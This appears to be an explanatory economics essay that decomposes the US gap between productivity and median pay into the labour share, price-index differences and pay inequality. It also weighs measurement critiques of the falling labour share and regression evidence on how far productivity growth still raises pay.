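$$\frac{M}{C} = \frac{Q}{H} \times \frac{W}{PQ} \times \frac{P}{C} \times \frac{M}{W/H}.$$

Real median compensation is the product of net productivity, the labour share of net output, the ratio of output prices to consumer prices, and the ratio of median pay to average pay. If the last three stay constant, real median compensation grows at the same rate as net productivity.

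A comparison that starts from gross productivity, or ends with wages instead of compensation, needs an extra factor:

$$\frac{Q}{H} = \frac{\text{gross output}}{H} \times \frac{\text{net output}}{\text{gross output}}, \qquad M = \text{median wage} \times \frac{\text{compensation}}{\text{wages}}.$$

Stansbury and Summers estimate that net productivity grew 75% between 1973 and 2016, while median compensation grew 11%. Median compensation in 2016 was therefore 37% lower than if it had kept pace with productivity (1.11 / 1.75 ≈ 0.63). Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel estimated the size of each part of the gap for 1973 to 2014 in the Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the Historic Divergence Between Productivity and a Typical Worker's Pay* (2015). The last column below applies their proportions to the 1973–2016 totals, assuming the proportions changed little in the two additional years.

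| Measure | Growth, 1973–2014 | Ratio to the row above | Reason for the difference | Share of the gap | Growth, 1973–2016 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net productivity | 72.2% | | | | 75% |
| Average compensation, output prices | 63.3% | 0.948 | Lower labour share | 11.5% | 66% |
| Average compensation, consumer prices | 42.5% | 0.873 | Consumer prices rose faster | 29.6% | 45% |
| Median compensation, consumer prices | 8.7% | 0.763 | Pay grew faster at the top | 58.9% | 11% |

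Each ratio isolates one factor. For example, 1.633 divided by 1.722 is 0.948, so labour's share of net output fell by about 5%. The three ratios multiply to 0.63, which matches the shortfall in the Stansbury and Summers figures.

Subtracting the growth percentages gives misleading shares because the ratios multiply. By subtraction, the last step, from 42.5% to 8.7%, accounts for 53% of the total difference. Bivens and Mishel instead use annual growth rates, which can be added, and get 59%.

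Depreciation and benefits matter less than these parts. Gross productivity grew 1.52% a year and median wages grew 0.09%, a gap of 1.43 percentage points. Subtracting depreciation lowers productivity growth to 1.33%, and adding benefits raises median pay growth to 0.20%. Together, these adjustments remove about a fifth of the gap.

### How the parts changed over time

The labour share contributed little to the gap over the whole period because it rose in some years and fell in others. Bivens and Mishel calculate these contributions, in percentage points a year. A negative number means the factor narrowed the gap.

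| Period | Pay inequality | Labour share | Price indices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1979 | 0.48 | −0.13 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| 1979–1995 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 1.24 |
| 1995–2000 | 1.04 | −0.61 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 2000–2007 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 1.34 |
| 2007–2014 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 1.21 |

Pay inequality widened the gap in every period, but the labour share became a large and persistent contributor only after 2000. From 2000 to 2014, inequality accounted for 45% of the gap, the labour share for 39% and prices for 16%.

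Median compensation grew fastest between 1995 and 2000, at 1.18% a year, but pay inequality also contributed most to the gap in those years, because average compensation grew almost twice as fast as the median. The stock market boom is probably part of the reason, because the compensation data count the gains executives make when they cash in stock options, and those gains rise with share prices.

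The figures for the 1970s are the least certain. An earlier decomposition, the Economic Policy Institute's *Reconciling growth in median hourly compensation and productivity growth, 1973-2011*, used gross productivity and attributed only 0.02 points a year to pay inequality between 1973 and 1979, and 0.46 to prices. Bivens and Mishel's decomposition of gross productivity attributes 0.48 to inequality and 0.12 to prices. Revised data and methods almost reversed the two contributions. The two decompositions agree closely on inequality from 1979 onwards, so the evidence that it held back median pay is much stronger for the 1980s than for the 1970s.

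### Accounts based on average pay

Several well-known studies find a much smaller gap because they compare productivity with average pay, which removes the inequality part from the start.

Feldstein used gross productivity in nonfarm business, which grew 1.9% a year between 1970 and 2006. Average compensation grew 1.2% a year when adjusted for consumer prices but 1.7% when adjusted for output prices, so using output prices for both pay and productivity removed 0.5 of the 0.7 percentage points between their growth rates. The remaining 0.2 points imply a slightly lower labour share, and labour's share of national income did fall from 66% to 64%. Feldstein considered a change of that size consistent with the theory that competition ties pay to productivity.

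The Bureau of Labor Statistics splits the gap for average pay in the same way. Its *Changes in the compensation–productivity gap* updates the work of Fleck and colleagues to 2015 and also gives the parts in percentage points a year. The parts do not sum exactly because of rounding.

| Period | Labour share | Price indices | Gap for average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
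| 1973–1990 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 1990–2000 | −0.08 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 2000–2015 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 1.13 |

The difference between consumer and output prices explains almost the whole gap in average pay between 1973 and 2000, which supports Feldstein. After 2000, the labour share explains more than half of the gap. Feldstein had found that prices still explained most of it between 2000 and the third quarter of 2007, when productivity grew 2.9% a year and compensation grew 2.5% in output prices and 1.7% in consumer prices. His data stopped just before the Great Recession. Fleck and colleagues included 2008 and 2009 and found that productivity had grown 2.5% a year since 2000 and compensation 1.1%, and that a falling labour share accounted for most of the difference.

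The price part is larger in the Bureau's figures than in Bivens and Mishel's, mainly because the two sources cover the prices of different sets of goods and services. The Bureau uses gross output in nonfarm business, while Bivens and Mishel use net output in the whole economy, which gives less weight to computers and other equipment that wears out quickly.

Lawrence's comparison in output prices showed average pay keeping up with net productivity until about 2000, but he accepts that workers did not share the gains equally. In his essay, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Ventilating Some US Labor Market Controversies* (2016), he argues that this is consistent with standard economics, because in many models of trade and technology inequality rises even though employers pay every worker their marginal product.

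### How much of the gap is a measurement error?

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a detailed case that the gap is mostly a mistake. Sherk (2013), in *Productivity and Compensation*, began with the starkest comparison, in which nonfarm productivity doubled between 1973 and 2012 while hourly wages in the Bureau's payroll survey fell 7%. He then changed one choice at a time:

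| Measure of pay | Growth, 1973–2012 |
|---|---|
| Production and nonsupervisory wages, consumer price index | −7% |
| Average compensation, consumer price index | 30% |
| Average compensation, a broader index of consumer spending | 56% |
| Average compensation, output prices | 77% |

By Sherk's count, 35% of the gap comes from the choice of pay measure, 44% from the price index and 21% from everything else. He calculates these shares by subtracting percentages, which gives more weight to the later steps. If growth rates are used instead, the shares are 44%, 40% and 16%.

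The weak point is the first step, which correctly adds benefits but also replaces the pay of nonsupervisory workers with an average that includes managers and executives. Some of what Sherk counts as mismeasurement is therefore rising pay inequality. Later in the paper, he acknowledges that median compensation has grown more slowly than average productivity, and attributes this to slower productivity growth among less skilled workers.

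Benefits also cannot explain much of the gap since 1979. Bivens and Mishel find that benefits rose from 7.2% of compensation in 1947 to 18.3% in 1979, but only to 19.7% by 2014. Most of the increase came while typical pay was still roughly keeping up with productivity.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate for the median worker, because Bivens and Mishel add benefits to median wages in the same proportion as for all employees. The Equitable Growth article *Rising U.S. compensation inequality and productivity growth* describes a study which found that, from 2007 to 2014, compensation grew faster than wages for highly paid workers but at about the same rate as wages for those in the middle.

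Sherk attributes much of the last 23 points, between 77% and 100%, to depreciation and import prices. For imports, he gives the example of manufacturers that pay $100 for a domestic input and then start buying a fifth of their supply from China at $50. Their average cost falls by 10%, but official statistics record the saving as higher productivity. Research he cites finds that such errors account for 7% to 18% of manufacturing productivity growth between 1997 and 2007.

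This may be a real flaw in the productivity figures, but it cannot explain the last 23 points. An error that overstates the quantity of output understates its price by the same proportion. Sherk adjusts pay with that same price, so the error would overstate productivity and real pay equally. By the labour share identity, the remaining difference is an 11.5% fall in labour's share of gross output (1.77 ÷ 2.00 = 0.885).

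Depreciation can explain some of the gap. Businesses have moved from long-lived factories towards computers and software, and the annual depreciation rate on equipment and software rose from about 14% in the early 1970s to 17% in the early 2000s. Whole-economy output per hour grew 69% gross and 58% net between 1973 and 2012. When Sherk adjusted both for inflation with the same price index, net output per hour grew 64%. About half of the 11-point difference therefore comes from a larger share of output going to replacements, and the rest from the slower rise in equipment prices.

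Both camps agree that net output better measures the income available to share. Sherk (2016), in *Workers' Compensation*, estimated that private-sector productivity had grown 81% since 1973 and average compensation 78%. Mishel replied in the Economic Policy Institute's *Connecting the dots on the divergence between pay and productivity* that the technical issues did not change the main finding about inequality. The two results are compatible because Sherk's figure is for average pay.

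### Why consumer prices rose faster than output prices

The choice of price index makes a large difference over four decades. Sherk calculates that $10,000 in 1973 was equivalent to $52,000 in 2013 according to the consumer price index, but to $38,000 according to the output price index for nonfarm business.

Part of the reason is that the indices cover different things. Besides imports and investment goods, Feldstein points to housing. The consumer price index includes the rental value of owner-occupied homes, which is not part of nonfarm business output.

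The formulas also differ. The consumer price index keeps the quantities in its basket fixed for some time, an approach known as a Laspeyres index. The output index is a Fisher index, which takes the geometric mean of two calculations, one with the old quantities and one with the new. With $p$ for prices, $q$ for quantities, and 0 and 1 for the earlier and later year,

$$L = \frac{\sum p_1 q_0}{\sum p_0 q_0}, \qquad F = \sqrt{\frac{\sum p_1 q_0}{\sum p_0 q_0} \times \frac{\sum p_1 q_1}{\sum p_0 q_1}}.$$

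Suppose a household buys ten meals and ten gadgets at $10 each. Meals then rise to $15 and gadgets fall to $8, so the household buys fifteen gadgets but still ten meals. The old basket now costs $230 instead of $200, so the Laspeyres index rises 15%. The new basket costs $270, 8% more than the $250 it would have cost at the old prices. The Fisher index rises only 11% because it allows for the switch to gadgets.

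Data collection may widen the difference further. The weights in the consumer price index come from a survey in which households remember their rent and utility bills better than small purchases. This gives too much weight to housing and energy, whose prices have risen quickly. The broader index of consumer spending uses a Fisher formula and sales records from businesses. Sherk cites a government comparison in which different weights added 0.66 points a year to the consumer price index, relative to the broader index, between 2002 and 2007.

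Switching between the two consumer indices raises compensation growth from 30% to 56%, and Sherk treats the switch as a technical correction. Bivens and Mishel object that the indices' different formulas account for only about a third of the difference between the broader index and their version of the consumer price index. They attribute the rest to purchases that households do not make, such as health care paid for by governments and employers, or computers bought by nonprofits. Those purchases do not belong in a measure of what a wage will buy. Recall errors probably explain some of the difference too.

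The part that comes from formulas and faulty memories is not a loss to anyone, but the part that comes from the contents of the baskets is, because an hour of work buys fewer consumer goods than it would have if consumer prices had risen only as fast as output prices. Bivens and Mishel ask why cheaper computers, which cut firms' costs, did not also slow the rise in consumer prices. They suggest growing monopoly power in consumer industries as one possible answer, but give no evidence for it.

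### Which question each choice answers

Most of the dispute disappears once each side states the question it is answering. Bivens and Mishel's figures can be used to calculate how far pay fell behind net productivity between 1973 and 2014 under each set of measurement choices.

| Question | Pay | Price index | Shortfall in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did labour and capital divide the income? | Average | Output prices for both | 5% |
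| Did the purchasing power of workers as a group keep up with output? | Average | Consumer prices for pay, output prices for productivity | 17% |
| How far did rising inequality hold back typical pay? | Median | The same index for both | 28% |
| Did the median worker's purchasing power keep up with output? | Median | Consumer prices for pay, output prices for productivity | 37% |

Feldstein and Lawrence are right that the first number is small, at least for the years before 2000, but that doesn't mean the median worker's living standard nearly kept up with productivity. The 37% figure is a fair answer to the last question, but it overstates what employers or high earners gained at typical workers' expense, because more than a quarter of it comes from prices.

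The Economic Policy Institute has since conceded much of the point about prices in practice. It now adjusts both productivity and pay using consumer prices and attributes its whole gap to inequality, a change that the website *Productivity, Wages, and Corporate Profits* dates to August 2021. In the 2015 version, pay for production and nonsupervisory workers grew 9% between 1973 and 2014 while productivity grew 72%, a shortfall of 37%. In the July 2026 index, pay grew 17% and productivity 63% over the same years, a shortfall of 28%. Data revisions contributed to the change, but the new shortfall matches the 2015 decomposition's shortfall for the median worker without the price part.

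The argument over the remaining 28% is about why pay grew faster at the top. Sherk argues that computers made skilled workers far more productive, while waiting tables or feeding nursing home residents takes as many people as it did in the 1970s. Bivens and Mishel reply that better equipment, which accounts for about 40% of productivity growth since 1979, reached most kinds of work, including shop checkouts with bar-code scanners. Low-wage workers also became better educated. The share with at least some college education rose from 25% in 1979 to 45% in 2014.

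They also argue that skill can't explain the gap because too few people's earnings kept up with productivity. Between 1979 and 2013, net productivity grew 62%. Annual earnings grew 15% for the bottom 90% of earners, 37% for those between the 90th and 95th percentiles, 60% for those between the 95th and 99th, and 138% for the top 1%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it adjusts earnings for consumer prices but productivity for output prices. Adjusted for consumer prices, productivity grew only about 44%, so earnings outpaced it for the top 5% and lagged only slightly for the group just below them. Earnings for the bottom 90% still fell far behind, but that fits either explanation because none of these figures measures what individual workers produced.

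## How much of the fall in the labour share depends on measurement

In the official figures, a falling labour share has held back average pay since about 2000. Whether that fall is real depends partly on accounting. Statisticians measure wages and benefits fairly well because employers report them. But they need conventions to decide whether a law partner's income is pay or profit, or whether new software is a cost or an investment. Economists have identified five measurement problems of this kind that can exaggerate the fall. Correcting them removes much of the American decline before 2000 and considerably less of the decline since.

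### The income of the self-employed

No record shows how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work. The economist Jared Bernstein recalls in econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that his meagre income as a self-employed musician felt like earnings, but he finds it harder to classify the income of someone who owns a hedge fund or a medical practice.

The Bureau's assumption of equal hourly pay for the self-employed and employees gives

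$$\text{labour share} = \text{employees' share} \times \left(1 + \frac{\text{hours of the self-employed}}{\text{hours of employees}}\right).$$

Employees' compensation averaged 53.3% of nonfarm business income in 2010–12, and the self-employed worked about 8.5% of all hours. With these figures, the formula gives a labour share of 58.3%.

Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, compared the pay that this method assigns to the self-employed with their actual income. The assigned pay was about 80% of actual income in 1948, 121% in 1987 and 55% in 2012. The 1987 figure implies a negative return on the capital in their businesses. Self-employment income had meanwhile risen sharply at the top, and the share going to the bottom 99% of taxpayers fell from 74% in 1948 to 45% in 2010. The Bureau still credited every self-employed person with an average wage.

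The published labour share was therefore too high in the 1980s, which exaggerated the later fall. Elsby and colleagues tried two other methods. One assumes that capital earns the same return in the businesses of the self-employed as elsewhere, and the other that labour's share of self-employment income is the same as in the rest of the economy. The published share fell 6.4 percentage points between the 1948–87 and 2010–12 averages, compared with 3.6 and 4.7 points under the alternatives. About a third of the published fall thus came from how self-employment income was split between labour and capital. Employees' share, which needs no assumption about the self-employed, fell 3.9 points.

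All three methods have given similar results since the mid-1990s, so the choice between them hardly affects the fall after 2000.

### Owners' pay reported as profit

Many economists exclude the self-employed by studying only corporations. In the national accounts, labour's share of American corporate income fell from 62.9% in 1978 to 57.9% in 2017. But people who own and run a corporation can often choose whether to call their income wages or profit, and tax law influences the choice.

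An ordinary company, or C corporation, pays corporate tax on its profits, and its owners pay tax again on dividends. An S corporation pays no corporate tax, and its profits go straight onto its owners' personal tax returns. S corporations and partnerships are known as pass-throughs for this reason. In 2017 an owner in the top bracket faced these tax rates:

| | Income taken as wages | Income taken as profit |
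|---|---|---|
| C corporation | 43.4% | 50.5% |
| S corporation | 43.4% | 39.6% |

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 made it cheaper for eligible firms to be S corporations, and many switched. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) used tax records to follow 183,000 firms that did so between 2000 and 2012. In the year of the switch, reported labour payments fell by about 2.3% of sales and profits rose by a matching amount. Changing tax status does not reduce the work a firm needs done, so by far the most likely explanation is that firms relabelled labour payments as profits.

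The effect was smaller at larger firms, and absent at those with sales above $100 million. Allowing for firm size, Smith and colleagues estimate that $99 billion of S corporations' profits in 2017 were really wages. Counting this amount as wages raises the corporate labour share by 0.89 percentage points.

Partnerships also distort the figures, because American statisticians exclude them from the corporate sector. Many law firms, consultancies and investment funds that might once have incorporated are now partnerships. These firms have a high labour share, so excluding them lowers the corporate average. When Smith and colleagues add the growth of partnerships since 1986 back into the corporate sector, its labour share rises by 0.79 percentage points.

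With both corrections, the corporate labour share fell to 59.5% in 2017, so the decline since 1978 was 3.4 points instead of 5.0, or 32% smaller. Other reasonable assumptions reduce the decline by between a quarter and two fifths. However, these estimates do not correct for some tax avoidance that has the opposite effect. When multinationals book American profits in tax havens, the American labour share looks too high.

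The S corporation correction appeared soon after 1986 and then grew only modestly, while the partnership correction made little difference until the late 1990s. Together they probably account for about one point of the fall since 2000. The corrected labour share was still near its 1978 level in the early 2000s, and all of its 3.4-point fall came afterwards. Correcting for pass-throughs therefore makes the break around 2000 look sharper.

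### Software and research counted as investment

Until 1999, American statisticians treated the software that businesses bought as a cost, like electricity. They then began to treat it as an investment, like a machine, and in 2013 they did the same with research and development and artistic originals. They also revised the figures for earlier years.

Here is an invented firm whose software spending grows from $10 to $50:

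| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $910 | $950 |
| Materials and services bought | $300 | $300 |
| Software bought | $10 | $50 |
| Staff pay | $360 | $360 |
| Value added, software as a cost | $600 | $600 |
| Labour share, software as a cost | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Value added, software as an investment | $610 | $650 |
| Labour share, software as an investment | 59.0% | 55.4% |

When statisticians treat software as a cost, they subtract it from sales, and labour's share is 60% in both years. When they treat it as an investment, they don't subtract it, so value added is higher, and they assign the whole increase to capital income. The labour share then falls by 3.6 points between the two years, although nobody's pay has changed.

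Much the same happens when a firm's own programmers write the software. Their salaries were always counted as compensation, but the software now also adds to output, and the addition is counted entirely as capital income. In-house work made up about three quarters of business spending on software, research and artistic originals in 2017.

Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, conclude that this change in accounting "entirely" explains the decline in the American labour share. Their accounts for private industries can be used to calculate employees' compensation as a share of value added under each treatment. The figures exclude self-employed people's pay, so the differences between rows matter more than the levels.

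| Treatment of software, research and artistic originals | 1947 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| As a cost, before depreciation | 51.5% | 52.3% |
| As an investment, before depreciation | 51.1% | 49.8% |
| As a cost, after depreciation | 55.8% | 59.1% |
| As an investment, after depreciation | 55.6% | 58.6% |

Before depreciation is subtracted, counting software and research as investment turns a slight rise in labour's share into a fall. Koh and colleagues get a similar result for the whole economy, dividing the income of the self-employed between labour and capital. They find that labour's share fell from 54.2% in 1947 to 51.0% in 2017 under current accounting rules, but had no trend when they treated software and research as costs. Research spending accounted for most of the difference before the 1980s, and software has accounted for most of it since.

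"Entirely" refers to the trend over seventy years, and a series with no trend over that period can still fall sharply from a peak in 2000. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the accounting change does not seem to explain the labour share's rise in the late 1990s or its decline in the 2000s. Smith and colleagues also interpret the result as flattening only the decline before 2000.

There is a good case for the current treatment, since a program that a firm uses for years is much like a machine. Koh and colleagues object mainly to counting all of the resulting income as capital income. Founders and engineers often accept lower wages in return for part of the company, so some of that income rewards their work. Koh and colleagues estimate how much from the proportion of research spending that goes on wages, about 59%. If that proportion of the income from software and research is counted as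 labour income, the downward trend in the labour share disappears.

Those research wages are already counted in compensation, however, so the 59% can only be a proxy for ownership stakes that the accounts miss. Koh and colleagues checked it against share-based pay at listed companies and again found no trend. Nobody knows whether the same proportion is right for software or for unlisted companies.

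### Depreciation and housing

Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, argues for subtracting depreciation when asking who ends up with the income. In an industry that relies on short-lived software, capital's gross share may be high, but much of that income is spent replacing old programs and so goes to the engineers who write the new ones.

Treating software and research as investment lowers the measured labour share much less once depreciation is subtracted. In the 2017 figures for private industry, it lowers the share by 2.5 percentage points before depreciation but only 0.5 points after, because 86% of the spending on software and research offset wear and obsolescence.

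In their decomposition, Bivens and Mishel found that labour's share of net output, which excludes depreciation, also fell substantially after 2000, so depreciation cannot account for all of the fall.

Housing affects the labour share because almost all the income from it counts as capital income, including the rent that statisticians treat homeowners as paying to themselves. If housing grows relative to the rest of the economy, labour's share falls even if employers don't change what they pay. Rognlie found that housing accounted for the whole long-run rise in capital's share in the G7 countries. Between 1948 and 2010, capital income from housing rose from roughly 3% of net private income to 9%, while income from all other capital fell from 23% to 20%.

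His American figures show the same pattern over the long run, but not around 2000:

| Share of US net private income | 1950s | 1990s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 5.3% | 8.4% | 8.2% |
| Other capital | 22.0% | 19.2% | 19.4% |

Housing's share slipped slightly between the 1990s and the 2000s, so it cannot account for a fall in labour's share. The average share of other capital also hardly changed, partly because labour's share was near a peak at the start of the 2000s and much lower by the end. In any case, the Bureau's labour share for nonfarm business excludes owner-occupied homes.

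Housing matters more in comparisons between countries. Dwellings make up 1% of the fixed assets of American corporations but 16% in the European Union and 30% in France, where the bodies that run rent-controlled housing count as corporations. Gutiérrez and Piton (2020), in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share*, point out that many countries also include some self-employed people in the corporate sector, often without counting any of their income as pay. In Italy these people work 15% of the sector's hours.

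After correcting for both problems, Gutiérrez and Piton found that between 1970 and 2015 the labour share was stable or rose in every major advanced economy except the United States and Canada. Their starting year also matters, because labour shares rose during the 1970s and studies that begin later in the decade start from a higher level. The corrections cast doubt on a worldwide decline, but they do not remove the decline in the United States.

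### Pay in company shares

Some employees receive shares or stock options as part of their pay, and official figures miss part of this income. National accountants leave out capital gains. They try to count one common kind of stock option when employees exercise it, but omit another kind, which the tax authorities treat as a source of capital gains.

*Human Capitalists* (Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan, 2021) estimates that share-based pay makes up 36% of highly skilled workers' compensation in American manufacturing. Counting this pay as labour income removes about a third of the fall in manufacturing's labour share, and nearly all of the fall in the share going to highly skilled workers. An earlier version of the research put the correction at about 30% for the whole economy, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

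*The Rise of Human Capitalist* (2018), an earlier paper by the same economists, used hand-collected data on the number of shares firms had reserved for employees' options. This measures pay only indirectly, since employees may never receive all of those shares.

It is also debatable how much of what an employee makes from shares is pay. If an engineer receives shares worth $50,000 and sells them years later for $80,000, the first $50,000 is clearly pay. An outside investor holding the same shares would also have made the other $30,000, so it looks more like a return on capital, unless the engineer accepted a lower salary because they expected that gain.

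Stock options also raised the labour share temporarily around 2000, because the accounts count some of them as pay. Elsby and colleagues found that a small group of industries, covering investment banking and technology, accounted for about half of the rise and fall in employees' share between 1998 and 2003. Stock options are one reason why a comparison that starts in the boom exaggerates the later fall.

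Counting company stock granted to engineers and some of business owners' profits as labour income raises the labour share and average pay, but doesn't change median pay. With these corrections, less of the gap between productivity and typical pay is due to the fall in the labour share and more is due to pay inequality, though the gap is no smaller.

### Why the corrections cannot be added up

The studies attribute about a third of the decline each to how self-employment, pass-throughs and share-based pay are measured, and all of it to how software and research are measured. These estimates add up to about twice the decline.

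But these are fractions of different declines. Elsby and colleagues studied nonfarm business and compared the postwar decades with 2010–12. Smith and colleagues studied corporations from 1978 to 2017, Koh and colleagues studied the whole economy from 1947, and Eisfeldt and colleagues studied mainly manufacturing. A third of the fall in manufacturing's labour share is a much smaller part of the fall in the whole economy's labour share.

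Some of the corrections also reclassify the same income. A law partner's earnings are self-employment income, so the partnership correction and the methods that Elsby and colleagues tested both apply to them. An engineer's stock options can count twice, as share-based pay and as labour's part of the income from research.

The adjustments for depreciation and software also overlap. Suppose that $45 of the $50 the invented firm spends on software in the later year replaces obsolete programs. Net value added is then $605, ignoring other depreciation, and labour's share of it is 59.5%. Treating software as a cost again would raise that share by only half a point, compared with 4.6 points when depreciation is not deducted.

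Even when corrections deal with separate income, their combined effect is not exactly the sum of their individual effects. The two pass-through corrections add up to 1.68 points when made separately, but come to 1.60 points when made together. This is because bringing partnerships back adds $1.07 trillion to corporate income, which makes the $99 billion of relabelled wages a smaller fraction of the total.

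### The fall since 2020

The Bureau's labour share has averaged 55.5% since the start of 2020, down from 61.7% in the 1990s, according to S&P Global (2026). Most of the data behind the corrections end by 2017. Measurement can explain the further drop only if the income that official figures misclassify has kept growing quickly since then.

The 2017 tax reform lowered the tax rate on C corporations and gave owners of pass-throughs a new deduction. Both changes made it more attractive for owners to take income as profit rather than wages, so this relabelling has probably increased, but none of these studies measures by how much.

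The argument over measurement revived in 2026. Marginal Revolution's *Capital Gains Can Be Labor Income* (2026) reports that Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, two of Smith's co-authors, attribute a substantial part of the decline to pass-throughs and share-based pay. The newsletter Platypus Economics calls the one-third estimate for pass-throughs "a meaningful correction". That is fair for corporations between 1978 and 2017, which the estimate covers, but it would be a mistake to reduce the fall since 2020 by a third as well.

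The Tax Foundation, a policy institute, argues that labour's share of private income, after subtracting depreciation and taxes, was within its historical range in the second quarter of 2026. It also points out that tariff revenue raises the non-labour share of income even though nobody receives it as profit, so higher tariffs can lower the measured labour share without transferring income from workers to owners. Such taxes did not cause the earlier decline, since in Elsby and colleagues' data taxes on production took 9.9% of nonfarm business income in both 1948–87 and 2010–12.

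The historical range is a lenient test, because the labour share can fall far below its 2000 level and still be above its lowest point. Subtracting taxes and depreciation also does not explain why corporate profits reached a record share of GDP in 2026. Shifts between industries do not seem to have been unusually important either, since Liberty Street Economics finds that they contributed about as much to changes in the labour share after the pandemic as in earlier periods.

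Karabarbounis's 2024 review extended earlier studies with newer data and found that the labour share had continued to decline in the United States, in other countries and in various industries. He is less reassuring about other countries than Gutiérrez and Piton are, but they agree that the share has fallen in the United States.

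## Whether faster productivity growth still raises pay: the regression evidence

Economists test whether faster productivity growth would still raise pay by checking whether pay has grown faster in the years when productivity did. The size of the gap between pay and productivity does not answer this question. The test is possible because American productivity growth has varied enough over time. In Stansbury and Summers' figures, it averaged 2.6% a year between 1950 and 1973, 1.2% between 1973 and 1996, 2.3% between 1996 and 2003, and about 1.2% between 2003 and 2014.

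Regression studies find that most of an extra percentage point of productivity growth has reached average and median pay since the mid-1970s. Estimates for the two decades before the pandemic are lower, and one estimate for typical workers is close to zero.

### How the regression works

Stansbury and Summers estimate the equation

$$\overline{\Delta \ln w}_t = c + \beta\,\overline{\Delta \ln q}_t + \gamma\,\bar{u}_t + \delta\,\bar{u}_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

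where $w$ is hourly pay in consumer prices, $q$ is net output per hour in the whole economy, $u$ is the unemployment rate among people aged 25 to 54, and a bar marks an average over three years. As before, $\beta$ is 1 under full linkage and 0 under full delinkage.

The equation uses growth rates because any two series that trend upwards look related. It averages over three years because many employers change pay infrequently and need time to tell whether a rise in output per hour will last. The unemployment terms account for employers giving smaller raises when many people are looking for work. They also guard against the bias that arises if firms lay off their least productive workers first, since a recession then raises measured productivity just as it weakens pay.

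Feldstein had run a simpler regression on data for 1947 to 2006, using growth in productivity to explain growth in average pay, both in current dollars. The coefficient on productivity growth in the same year was 0.79. When he added productivity growth in the two previous years, the total effect rose to 0.94, which was not statistically different from 1.

However, using current dollars puts inflation on both sides of the equation. If productivity grew 2% every year while inflation moved between 2% and 10%, pay that only kept up with prices would produce a coefficient of 1. This probably explains some of Feldstein's 0.94. His equation was also less accurate after the 1990s. It was almost exactly right on average in that decade, but overpredicted pay growth by 0.43 percentage points a year between 2000 and late 2007.

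### Estimates for the United States

| Pay measure | Period | Coefficient | Standard error | Significantly different from 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1975–2015 | 0.73 | 0.16 | No |
| Production and nonsupervisory | 1975–2015 | 0.53 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Average | 1950–2015 | 0.77 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Average | 1975–2015 | 0.74 | 0.14 | No |
| Average | 2000–2015 | 0.40 | 0.14 | Yes |

The last column uses the 5% significance level. All five coefficients differ significantly from zero. Stansbury and Summers describe the estimate for average pay since 1950 as not significantly different from 1, but their test of that difference gives a p-value of 0.03.

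The result for median pay is striking because median pay barely grew over those decades. It is also imprecise. Two standard errors either side of 0.73 gives a range of about 0.4 to 1.05, so the data cannot rule out either full linkage or a link of less than half. The coefficient lies between 0.65 and 1 in most of their alternative versions of the regression, but it drops to 0.33 when they compare pay and productivity only within the same year.

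The coefficient of 0.40 for average pay since 2000 comes from 16 observations. Each is a three-year average that shares two of its years with the next, so only six don't overlap, and the regression has to estimate four numbers from them. Adding a time trend raises the coefficient to 0.79, and the other versions of the regression give values in between. That range is too wide to show how much the link between productivity and pay has weakened, if it has.

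Pay and productivity rose nearly together before 1973, yet the coefficient for average pay in that period is only 0.58. Productivity growth hardly varied between 1956 and 1965, so those years provide little evidence of how pay responds when it changes. When Stansbury and Summers drop them, the coefficient rises to 0.82. This is another reason to be cautious about low estimates, which can result from steady productivity growth as well as from a weak link between productivity and pay.

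Errors in counting hours can also push the estimates up. Because average pay and productivity are both measured per hour, an undercount of hours raises both by the same percentage and makes them look more closely linked than they are. Stansbury and Summers argue instead that such errors do not matter, because the two measures share the same denominator. Median pay is less affected by this problem because it comes from a household survey of wages.

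In a VoxEU column, Stansbury and Summers use their coefficients to estimate how much the productivity slowdown reduced pay. They calculate that median and average pay would have been about 41% higher by 2016 if productivity had kept growing as fast after 1973 as before. (Compounding the growth rates they report, 2.7% a year instead of 1.3%, gives more than 50%.) They also estimate that median pay would have been about 33% higher if the ratio of average to median pay had stayed at its 1973 level, and 4% to 8% higher if the labour share had stayed constant.

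The slowdown in productivity growth may have cost the median worker as much as rising inequality did. But this calculation applies a coefficient estimated from three-year fluctuations to four decades, and nobody knows whether it holds over so long a period.

### Other parts of the wage distribution and other countries

Stansbury and Summers also ran the regression for wages at different points of the distribution between 1975 and 2015:

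| Percentile | 10th | 20th | 30th | 40th | 50th | 60th | 70th | 80th | 90th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The coefficients at the 10th, 30th and 95th percentiles are not significantly different from zero. Leaving out benefits probably lowers these estimates, since the coefficient at the median is 0.60 for wages alone and 0.73 for total compensation.

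There is no obvious reason why productivity would matter so much at the 20th percentile and so little at the 30th, so most of the variation between neighbouring percentiles is probably noise. The table is evidence against the idea that only high earners gain when productivity growth speeds up, because the link is no stronger at the 90th percentile than at the 40th. The table doesn't cover the top 5%, whose pay also counts in average pay.

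For average pay in other large economies, the coefficients vary widely:

| Country | Period | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1996–2015 | 1.55 |
| Canada | 1972–2015 | 0.95 |
| West Germany | 1972–1990 | 0.88 |
| Italy | 1985–2015 | 0.42 |
| France | 1972–2015 | 0.32 |
| Germany, reunified | 1993–2015 | 0.23 |
| Japan | 1997–2014 | 0.20 |

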